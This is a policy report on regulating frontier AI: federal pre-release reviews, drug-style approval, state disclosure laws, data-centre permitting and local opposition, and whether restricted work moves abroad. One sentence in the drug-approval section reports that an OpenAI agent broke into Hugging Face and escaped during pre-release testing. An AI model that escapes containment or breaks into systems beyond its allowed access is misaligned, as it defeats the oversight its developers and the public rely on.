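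Developers disagree about how much power a statute should give the government. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI proposed in June to require CAISI evaluations of the most capable models without letting officials stop a release, according to longform.social. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian-led body. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that such decisions should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

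### Approval as medicines and aircraft have it

Supporters of compulsory approval often point to medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that a product is safe enough before selling it. The public therefore doesn't have to learn from accidents which products are dangerous. The rule also makes companies produce evidence. Drug companies run large trials mainly because they can't sell their drugs without them, while AI developers choose what to test and how much to publish.

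US drug regulation already includes a version of the 30-day review. A company that wants to begin testing a drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Because slow officials don't delay the project, the same rule for AI would prevent the kind of queue that held up American drone operators.

Final approval takes much longer. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about a year, and on an urgent one in about eight months. Fable 5 would have been Anthropic's best public model for less than three months. With a one-year review, developers would be selling models several generations behind the ones they used themselves, and this gap creates its own dangers. AI developers also lack the patent protection that helps drug companies tolerate the wait. Drug patents keep competitors away for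 years, and American law can extend them to make up for some of the time spent on approval.

Aviation shows how hard it is for officials to keep up with the companies they regulate. The Federal Aviation Administration, short of specialists, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the agency then grounded the plane in the United States for 20 months. CAISI already relies on developers' help. OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington during the GPT-5.6 tests, and Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for government evaluations. This help makes reviews faster but leaves the reviewers more dependent on the companies.

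The comparison with drug approval is weakest on what to measure. Doctors can count how many patients recover, but nobody has an accepted test for whether a model will pursue its own aims or help a skilled attacker. The 2026 reviews dealt almost entirely with hacking. Approval at release would also come too late for some accidents. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 escaped during pre-release testing. To catch that kind of failure, a law would need an earlier checkpoint, like the FDA's check before human trials, or limits on training.

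### How long the arrangement might last

A new president could end the federal reviews by signing an order. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court and provides no new money. Because the framework is secret, outsiders might not notice if officials stopped applying it.

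Because no statute governs the reviews, the government can also tighten them easily. Within six months it went from a promise of voluntary testing to an emergency shutdown, then to approved customer lists and a request to pause a line of research, all without a vote in Congress. It loosened some of these measures quickly too. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, whereas American nuclear regulators seldom removed a requirement once they had added it. The restrictions on Mythos have lasted longer, probably because that version would help attackers most.

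Congress has been slow to replace this arrangement with firmer rules. Altman told Axios that he had expected a "basic framework" after he first testified in 2023, and that lawmakers find it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. Developers have reasons to keep the reviews going in some form, because they want customers and foreign governments to trust their models and because a predictable 30-day check is better for them than another surprise order.

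### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that require disclosure but not approval. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

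New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing an official's approval, and faced a penalty for getting it wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, which dropped the ban but set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's law also relies on disclosure.

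Like the duties in the EU's AI Act, these state laws add almost nothing to the time a developer needs to release a model. A developer could publish a report describing serious risks and release the model the next day. But state laws are harder to undo than an executive order, since a legislature has to repeal them or Congress has to override them. California's law also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, which the federal order does not require.

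## Data centres: permits, power and local opposition

The federal reviews of 2026 delayed finished models by a few weeks each. Opponents of data centres can act years earlier, before any chips are installed. Counties and towns make most of the permitting decisions, so the White House often can't get approval for projects it supports.

### From a site to running chips

A company planning a large data centre in the United States usually secures an option on land near a high-voltage power line. Where local zoning already allows data centres, it then needs little more than a site plan and building permits. Elsewhere it must ask the county to rezone the land, which means public notices, hearings and a vote by elected officials. Rezoning takes several months if it goes smoothly, but can take much longer if it is contested. In Fairfax County, Virginia, planners shelved a $165 million project in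 November 2022. The developer applied again in February 2024 and won initial approval that September, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

Federal environmental review applies only to projects that need a federal permit, federal money or federal land, so many data centres on private land avoid it. Some states, including New York and California, have their own review laws that cover more projects.

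How long an air permit takes depends on the generators. Almost every data centre has diesel generators for emergencies, and a state can usually approve those within months. Gas turbines that run all day emit far more. The Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction starts if pollution would exceed a certain level, and regulators have a year to decide once the application is complete.

The builder also asks the local utility for power. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the load, plans upgrades, orders equipment and builds substations and lines, some of which need their own approvals. The process now takes four years on average, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. Building the shell of the data centre takes only 18 to 24 months.

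| Step | Typical time | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning, if needed | Several months to a year, longer if contested | Grid studies and permit applications, but not construction |
| Federal environmental review, if it applies | One to two years | Rezoning and design |
| Air permit | Months for backup generators, a year or more for large gas turbines | Rezoning, design and some construction |
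| Building the shell | 18 to 24 months | The utility's work |
| Grid connection | About four years | Everything else |

Access to power now limits most data centre construction. If a company applies for rezoning and a grid connection on the same day, the connection takes at least four years, and construction takes 21 months after rezoning, then rezoning could take 27 months instead of nine without delaying the opening.

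This slack disappears in two situations. A utility may refuse to order expensive equipment for a project without zoning approval, in which case a zoning dispute also delays the power. And when a company generates its own electricity, the most popular way to avoid the grid queue, the zoning vote and the air permit may determine when its data centre can open.

### How much of the wait is legal

The four-year wait for power has both legal and physical causes. State regulators have to approve some new lines, and neighbours can fight those as hard as they fight the data centre. After the Fairfax project won its initial approval, its opponents turned to fighting the substation and transmission lines it would need. In 2025, Anthropic, which has an interest in faster approvals, blamed yearslong delays on overlapping permits, approvals for transmission lines and slow grid connections.

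Much of the wait to build a data centre would remain even if every permit were granted in a day. Large transformers often take two years or more to arrive, and a big gas turbine ordered now will probably take several. A shortage of chips also limits how many can be installed in a finished building, because only a few factories can do the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory.

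Many announced projects were also never likely to open on time. According to SynMax, which sells construction data, nearly 600 American projects totalling more than 30 gigawatts (GW) were once due to come online in 2026. It now expects around 200 to do so, totalling about 10 GW. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data Center Watch counted 120 projects disrupted by local opponents in the first half of 2026, but many of those were still seeking approval and could not have opened that year. Most of the 20 GW shortfall must have other causes, such as late equipment, lack of power and announcements that were mainly speculative.

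Speculative applications also delay serious builders. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, and a utility that has to study every application takes longer to reach the real ones. By August 2026 companies had asked to connect 474 GW of new demand to the main Texas grid, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to the law firm Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The total is about five times the grid's record demand.

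### Who objects, and what governments have done

The opponents are mostly residents worried about electricity bills, water, noise and property values. They come from both parties. Data Center Watch found that 55 per cent of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025 were Republicans. It counted 142 opposition groups in March 2025. The number rose from 396 at the end of that year to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026), but had reached only 843 by the middle of 2026.

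Few of the local groups opposing data centres are trying to slow AI itself. That makes them less useful to people who are, because a company can satisfy many of these groups by paying for its own power lines, using less water or building a few miles away.

Local governments have gone furthest in restricting data centres. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August 2026 that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new building. Some acted before any company had shown interest. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists a six-month pause in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal, and a pause in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications.

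States have been more hesitant. Legislators in at least 15 states proposed moratoria. Maine's passed both chambers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for data centres above 20 megawatts (MW), according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. On 14 July, Governor Hochul ordered a separate one-year pause for data centres of 50 MW or more. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country, and nearly 12 GW of data centres were then waiting to connect to New York's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters. The order covers only state environmental permits, not local ones, and exempts projects whose state applications were already complete, as well as sites used mainly for research, medicine, education or manufacturing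 (MeriTalk).

Texas mattered more, because so many companies had gone there for its light rules. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue for the main state grid and halted new connections until the audit ended. BloombergNEF analysts warned that this could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). But the order did not ban construction, and it did not automatically affect existing sites or those on other grids (Bavto (2026), in *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). The grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December. By 18 November state environmental regulators were reviewing data centre permits again (Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

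If the audit removes speculative requests, it could even speed up serious projects, but the politics may turn against those projects. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

On the same day as that election, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. The side that wanted restrictions won 40 of them, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). The measures ranged from temporary pauses to outright bans.

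In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt new AI data centres until national safeguards were in place. Members of both parties have now proposed federal moratoria, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article that opposes them, *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition*. None has become law, and President Trump, who has ordered agencies to build data centres faster, would probably veto one.

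Lawsuits affect fewer projects but can stop very large ones. In December 2023 Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned land for the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion group of data centres beside a Civil War battlefield. A judge dismissed one challenge in October 2024. In August 2025, 20 months after the rezoning, another judge voided it because the county had not advertised the hearings properly, which put the whole project in doubt. The developers appealed.

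### What the counts measure

Most of the figures in news reports come from Data Center Watch. It is funded by 10a Labs, which does research for AI and technology firms, and uses both language models and human analysts to compile its database (Exponent (2025)). Its totals have grown quickly.

| Period | Compiled by | Projects | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | 12 or more | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
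| April to June 2025 | Data Center Watch | 20 or so | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Not given | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled only |

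The annual figure for 2025 comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), the first-quarter figure from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and the second-quarter figure from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The Relae count comes from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally rejected seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. A year earlier, Relae had counted seven cancellations. Its total can't be compared with Data Center Watch's because it excludes projects that were only delayed.

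Data Center Watch counts a project as delayed if opposition or regulation has disrupted its original timetable and the developer is still seeking approval. It counts the project's full value, however short the delay. In July 2024, for example, planners in Powhatan County, Virginia, deferred a $3 billion data centre. The county approved it three months later, but Data Center Watch still counted all $3 billion as delayed in March 2025 because the project needed a new substation, which opponents might also fight.

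Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if officials reject it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition. If the developer then proposes something similar nearby, it counts as a new project. The largest blocked project in Data Center Watch's first report was Tract's $14 billion plan near Phoenix, Arizona. Residents forced Tract to withdraw in May 2024, but by August it had announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond, Virginia, and returned three months later with a smaller building on the same site. These two projects made up about four-fifths of the $18 billion the report counted as blocked, so most of the blocked activity had reappeared, at least as a plan, within a few months.

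The counts also miss some effects of opposition, such as when a developer avoids a hostile county from the start or pays for a new substation to win a vote. Data Center Watch itself warns that utilities, markets and incentives contribute to delays, so opposition doesn't account for the full totals.

### Compared with everything else under construction

None of the counts includes a total in gigawatts, but the reported prices allow a rough conversion. The Powhatan project was to cost $3 billion for 300 MW and the original DC Blox project $500 million for 50 MW, or $10 billion per gigawatt in both cases. At that price, the $198 billion of projects disrupted in the first half of 2026 would represent about 20 GW. But the $10 billion probably excludes chips, and a gigawatt of AI data centre with chips can cost $35 billion or more. If all the announced values included chips, the disrupted capacity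 would be under 6 GW. The true figure is probably between these two estimates.

That is large compared with the roughly 10 GW that SynMax expects to open in 2026, but most of the disrupted projects would have opened over several later years, and many still will. If 28 per cent of their value was actually blocked, as in the first report, the loss was between 1.6 and 5.6 GW before subtracting projects that were revived elsewhere.

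A comparison with spending plans gives a similar result. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, including on chips and sites abroad, according to Fortune's October figures. The disrupted $198 billion equals about a quarter of that, but it is the full value of projects that would take several years to build. Goldman Sachs expects the four companies to spend $5.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030, an average of almost $900 billion a year, according to Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline*.

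Opposition has not visibly reduced total building. Construction starts were still rising steeply in October 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. But the industry has little spare capacity to make up for any loss. Only 1.4 per cent of the space in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of the year, according to the property firm CBRE. Vincent (2026, *CBRE*) lists local approvals, along with power and fibre connections, as a constraint on where companies can build.

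### xAI in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI built faster than any other developer and hardly waited for permits. In June 2024 it announced that it would put a supercomputer, Colossus, in a former appliance factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, so it did not need to construct a new building. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In July Musk said that training had begun.

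The turbines had no air permits. The county health department accepted that they didn't need any, because federal rules exempt certain movable engines that stay in one place for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, argued that the exemption did not cover turbines of this size, but this dispute came after the computer was built.

| Date | Construction and use | Permits and disputes |
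|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Training begins | No air permit for the turbines |
| January 2025 | | xAI applies for a permit for 15 turbines |
| February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3, which it trained at the site | |
| March 2025 | xAI buys a second Memphis site, for Colossus 2 | |
| April 2025 | | The law centre publishes aerial photographs of 35 turbines |
| June 2025 | | The civil rights group NAACP gives notice that it will sue |
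| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 | The county approves 15 turbines |
| January 2026 | | The federal environment agency makes clear that such turbines are not exempt |

By the time the county approved any turbines, xAI had been training models for almost a year. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators also let them run temporarily without a permit. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and the NAACP sued in April over the turbines that had been running without a permit.

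Opponents got xAI to remove some turbines and install pollution controls on the permitted ones, and the federal clarification makes it riskier for other companies to take the same approach. Penalties under the Clean Air Act can exceed $120,000 a day for each violation, although regulators usually settle for much less. But no authority stopped the turbines, so the dispute probably didn't delay any training run. Even a penalty of several hundred million dollars would have been a modest price for having a computer worth billions of dollars at least a year earlier.

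Nuclear builders could not have done what xAI did, because they needed an operating licence before switching a plant on. A permit requirement delays a project only if somebody enforces it before the project starts or can quickly shut the project down afterwards. xAI also relied on conditions that most builders lack: an empty factory, officials who wanted the investment, a supply of movable turbines and a willingness to accept bad publicity.

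### How builders and the federal government respond

The federal government has mostly tried to remove federal steps from the approval process. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW of power or cost at least $500 million, to exempt more of them from environmental review, and to offer federal land for them. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would let companies start building the non-polluting parts of a site before getting an air permit.

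The Supreme Court has also made it harder to sue over thin environmental reviews, as campaigners did successfully in the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the justices ruled 8–0 that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer to them on how much detail to include. A lower court had faulted the review of a Utah railway for neglecting the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. A federal agency that approves a power line can now argue more confidently that it need not assess the data centre the line will supply.

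These changes don't help much with a hostile county board, because zoning remains a local power and federal review was never the main obstacle for a data centre on private land. Federal regulators are also writing rules to speed up large grid connections, but Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* forecasts that such reforms will take years to have an effect.

Companies that can't wait for grid power generate their own. OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's Hyperion campuses rely on natural gas turbines, which can run around the clock and are fairly quick to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Even so, power plants for the largest sites can take years and cost billions (404 Media). They also need air permits, and Data Center Watch found that projects with their own power supplies tend to attract more opposition.

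Other builders go where officials are friendlier. Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia in data centre construction. The move can be short, as with Tract's new plan near Phoenix. But friendly officials can change their minds, as they did in Texas in August and in Loudoun County in September. American companies are also building abroad. OpenAI is a partner in a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW, although it needs American approval to receive the chips. Data Center Watch now reports similar local campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa, so moving abroad doesn't always avoid opposition.

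### Would blocked projects delay a training run?

Blocked projects are more likely to reduce the capacity that serves users than to delay the next frontier training run, at least until about 2028, because the sites for the next few runs already exist or are well under way. Epoch AI expected five campuses to reach about one gigawatt in 2026, for Anthropic and Amazon, xAI, Microsoft, Meta, and OpenAI. It found that such campuses take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach that size. New moratoria rarely stop work that already has permits, so a county vote in November 2026 mostly affects capacity planned for 2028 or later.

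A developer that is short of capacity can also choose what to cut. For example, a developer might expect to have 4 GW and plan to use 1 GW for a large training run, 1 GW for smaller experiments and 2 GW to answer customers' requests. If opponents block 1 GW, it can still do the training run on schedule by serving fewer customers, but it loses revenue, which may make it harder to pay for later data centres. Developers have strong reasons to protect the training run because they compete mainly on the quality of their best model.

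The 2028 generation is more exposed. Anthropic expects a frontier training run then to need a single 5 GW data centre, whereas serving users needs many sites around the country. Far fewer places can supply 5 GW. Suppose a developer has three candidate sites and opponents have a 50% chance of disrupting each, roughly the share of newly tracked large projects they disrupted in the second quarter of 2026. If the outcomes were independent, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were disrupted. The real risk is higher because a state or federal moratorium could hit several sites at once.

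Developers may also be able to spread a training run over several sites. Google already trains models across data centres up to about 100 miles apart, which lets it combine sites of 200 to 500 MW, according to TBPN Digest (2026). No other large company had done this at a comparable scale by January 2026. If rivals learn how, opponents would have to block many medium-sized sites to stop one run.

Even a real shortage of training capacity has a limited effect while compute is growing fast. If opposition leaves a developer with a share $s$ less compute than it planned, and compute for the largest runs grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the developer falls behind by

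$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)}{\ln g}$$

years. Suppose $g$ is 4, close to the pace of recent years. A 10 per cent shortfall then costs about one month, a 20 per cent shortfall two months, and a 30 per cent shortfall three. If growth slows to a doubling each year, these delays double.

Blocked projects have probably removed less than 20 per cent of the capacity due to open in 2028, because many delayed projects will still open and many withdrawn ones will reappear elsewhere. Developers can also cover part of any shortfall by cutting the compute that serves their customers. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the opposition seen up to late 2026 will delay frontier training by zero to two months. This estimate leaves out the further delay that could follow if developers also have to cut the large and growing amount of compute they use for experiments and for AI agents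 that do research.

Unlike state or local restrictions, a long federal moratorium would apply to all American developers at once, and they could not avoid it by moving to a friendlier state. Sites that already had permits would keep opening for two or three years, so the effect on training would be delayed. After that, the moratorium could set the frontier back by as much as its own length, unless American developers moved abroad or foreign developers caught up.

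## Bitcoin mining, stem cells and overseas computing: what moved when rules tightened

A federal moratorium on data centres would hold back the frontier only if nobody built the missing capacity abroad. Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies declined to pursue, expects that other countries usually would not build it. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need investors, educated workers, reliable courts and the prospect of profit together. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, it seldom reappears in another country. South Korea and China, for example, went on building reactors after the American programme stalled, but used types developed before 1970.

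This argument is about inventing a technology, because copying an existing one is much easier. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by Heninger's count only the United States and France developed them independently.

Matthew Barnett and the AI researcher Nora Belrose disagree. They fear that only something like a worldwide police state could enforce a lasting ban on advanced AI, partly because research would shift to countries with weaker rules. A developer can send software abroad in minutes, raise money in many countries and hire researchers willing to emigrate. Heninger accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research. Some of Heninger's examples, such as geoengineering and the cloning of soldiers, are also weak tests of whether work moves abroad, because few companies stood to make money by moving. Bitcoin miners, stem cell scientists and Chinese AI developers,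 by contrast, all had strong reasons to carry on when rules tightened.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find a correct one earns new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses all miners make each second. Analysts estimate it from how often miners find answers. In June 2021 China, then a major centre of Bitcoin mining, banned it.

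According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the world's Bitcoin mining power fell to 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) a second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December, about six months later, it was back to 194, almost its level before China's ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. The June low exaggerates the fall, because a single day's estimate depends more on luck than a monthly average does.

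| Exahashes a second | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 71 |
| China | None reported | 40 |
| Kazakhstan | 22 | 25 |
| Russia | 14 | 9 |
| Canada | 12 | 12 |
| World | 121 | 188 |

(The world totals, and some of the national figures, follow from the shares that Cambridge published.)

Miners who moved to the United States mostly chose states with cheap electricity, spare hosting space and friendly laws, above all Georgia. But China's ban did not cause all of the American growth. American mining had already grown by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, and China's share of the world total was falling sharply before the crackdown (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

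Miners who went to Kazakhstan had more trouble. Mining there peaked at 27 exahashes in October 2021. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to stop for a time. The government raised taxes on them and pursued those who had not registered.

Many Chinese miners seem to have stayed. Mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and can see roughly where they connect from, reported no Chinese activity in July and August 2021, then 22 per cent of the world total in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge thought it more likely that many miners had carried on in secret and disguised their location until they felt confident enough to stop. These disguises also make the national figures unreliable. For example, the pools reported that 3 per cent of mining took place in Germany, where Cambridge knew of no significant mining. China's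 reported share was still 21 per cent in January 2022, seven months after an outright ban.

Bitcoin's design helped the industry recover. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that coins appear at a nearly constant rate, however many machines are running. When Chinese machines shut down, the remaining miners earned more coins for the same electricity and had more money to expand. The ban set back growth in the world's mining computing power by about half a year and hardly changed the number of coins produced. Cambridge also cites research suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

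### American stem cell research after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can become any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Federal funding was controversial because scientists destroyed embryos to obtain the cells. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells kept growing in the laboratory) but not on new ones. The limit did not apply to private, state or local money. Most of the existing lines had little value for treating patients because researchers had grown them with mouse cells, which contaminated them.

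Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost as a result. Because the field was new and growing everywhere, they counted later papers that cited the leading papers from 1998 to 2000, rather than comparing the total number of papers before and after 2001. These citations show how much research built on the early discoveries. They made the same count for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that scientists discovered at about the same time. The Bush policy did not affect that field, so its growth suggests how fast stem cell research would otherwise have grown.

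If $S$ is the number of American papers building on the stem cell discoveries and $R$ is the number building on RNA interference, the shortfall is roughly

$$1-\frac{S_{\text{after}}/S_{\text{before}}}{R_{\text{after}}/R_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose $R$ goes from 100 to 300 while $S$ goes from 100 to 190. Stem cell research has nearly doubled, but it is 37 per cent below the expected 300. (These figures are invented, and the full model also adjusts for the age of each article and the calendar year.)

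Furman and colleagues found a shortfall of 35 to 40 per cent in American output, mostly between 2001 and 2003, followed by a recovery between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities almost fully caught up, and researchers who worked with foreign partners had a smaller shortfall than those who did not.

Elite universities recovered because they could find other money. Harvard raised funds from donors soon after the announcement, and private funding for the field seems to have been about as large as federal funding. Donors could replace the federal money because the government spent only about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. State money came too late to start the recovery, since the first state to hand out research grants, New Jersey, did so in December 2005. A laboratory that used private money for new cell lines and federal money for approved ones had to keep the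 two projects physically separate, which was easier for a rich university.

Few scientists had to emigrate. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden had more permissive rules, but very little money was available there, even compared with the restricted American budget. American scientists could instead divide a project so that foreign partners did the work that federal money could not support.

The estimate overstates what American scientists lost in stem cells if they took up RNA interference, the comparison field, unusually fast. Counting citations also misses research that started from new discoveries and did not cite the early papers. The study measures how American research performed against expectations, so it can't show whether foreign laboratories did the missing work.

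Heninger's prediction was fairly accurate for stem cells, because the American research community neither collapsed nor moved abroad. But the research recovered within a few years because the policy restricted only federal funding. Similar funding conditions would affect frontier AI developers much less, because they raise nearly all their money privately.

### Chinese developers and rented chips

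The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls apply to physical shipments, so Chinese developers rented chips in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) collects the best-documented cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in South-East Asia.

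Chinese companies typically leased space in data centres owned and run by non-Chinese companies, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). DeepSeek was an exception, training in China partly on Nvidia chips it had bought before the controls began. ByteDance has also pursued a $2.5 billion AI chip deployment in Malaysia while planning to buy more chips for use in China, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*.

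Training data is easy to move. Some engineers carried it to Malaysia on large hard drives and rented servers there, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025). At about four bytes a token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model take up roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on three or four large drives. A finished model is smaller. A director of the Chinese data centre company GDS told Asia Times that the US controls restricted shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

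It is much harder to say how much of the shortage the rented chips made up. By a rough calculation, if each of the 15,000 chips in the Tencent deal peaks at a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves a third of that, together they could perform about 10²⁶ operations in three months, the threshold in California's law. But a one-gigawatt American campus could hold about thirty times as many chips. Tan judged INF Tech's cluster big enough to adapt frontier models but far too small to train new ones.

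Nobody has published a total for rented capacity. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites Epoch AI data showing that American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million advanced chips sold since 2022, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Renting 1 per cent of the American companies' chips would give Chinese companies more than four times the capacity Tencent got from its Japanese deal. Demand for data centres in the region also suggests the total is large. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counted about 3 GW of capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, though not all of it was for Chinese customers.

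Rented chips were probably a great help to the few Chinese companies that could afford them, but they can't have closed the whole gap with the United States. Chinese developers also used smuggled and domestic chips and trained more efficiently, so the short lag between Chinese and American models doesn't show how much renting contributed.

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, was mapping how Chinese companies used foreign data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, links this to Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve more chips abroad because they expected new restrictions.

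The restrictions took effect a week later. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100 chips. The rule still applies if the work is split between sites that share it over a network. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

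According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule also requires licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States that file monthly reports.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises that firm's early estimate of the effect. By 4 December, the analysts had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled. That is almost as much as ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026, but less than 2 per cent of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for the year. The analysts expect Chinese developers to do more training at home and to use foreign data centres for answering customers' requests. They also estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips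 have reached China, which developers could use for that training.

### Moving the equipment

Mining machines are fairly small and work anywhere with cheap electricity and an internet connection, but restoring the lost capacity still took half a year. AI servers can also be shipped or flown, but a large training run needs thousands of them in one place, with fast connections between them, heavy cooling and as much power as a city. A developer that moved its chips would have to wait for a building and a power supply, or rent space in an existing data centre. Renting is much faster, as the Chinese developers showed, but few foreign sites have hundreds of megawatts free.

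An American developer would therefore find it easier to put its next data centre abroad than to move an existing one. If lawmakers debate a moratorium for a year before it takes effect, developers have time to do that. Any move would probably take one to three years, unless the developer already had a foreign campus under way, as OpenAI does through its partners in Abu Dhabi.

### Staff and customers

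Bitcoin miners employ few people and sell coins on a world market, so they have no customers to bring with them if they move. Most stem cell scientists had laboratories, students and families, and stayed where they were.

Frontier developers can move training abroad without moving most of their staff, because they serve customers over the internet and engineers can run a training job from another country. Moving headquarters is a much bigger step because the researchers have to agree to go. Heninger's argument about clusters is most convincing here. Developers hire from one another and depend on the same investors and suppliers, especially around San Francisco, and a company that left on its own would lose some of its best people to rivals that stayed. Even BASF kept laboratories in Europe when it moved its plant science headquarters to America.

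Companies can also move only the step that a rule restricts. Amazon did that with its drones when it tested them abroad.

### How far home law reaches

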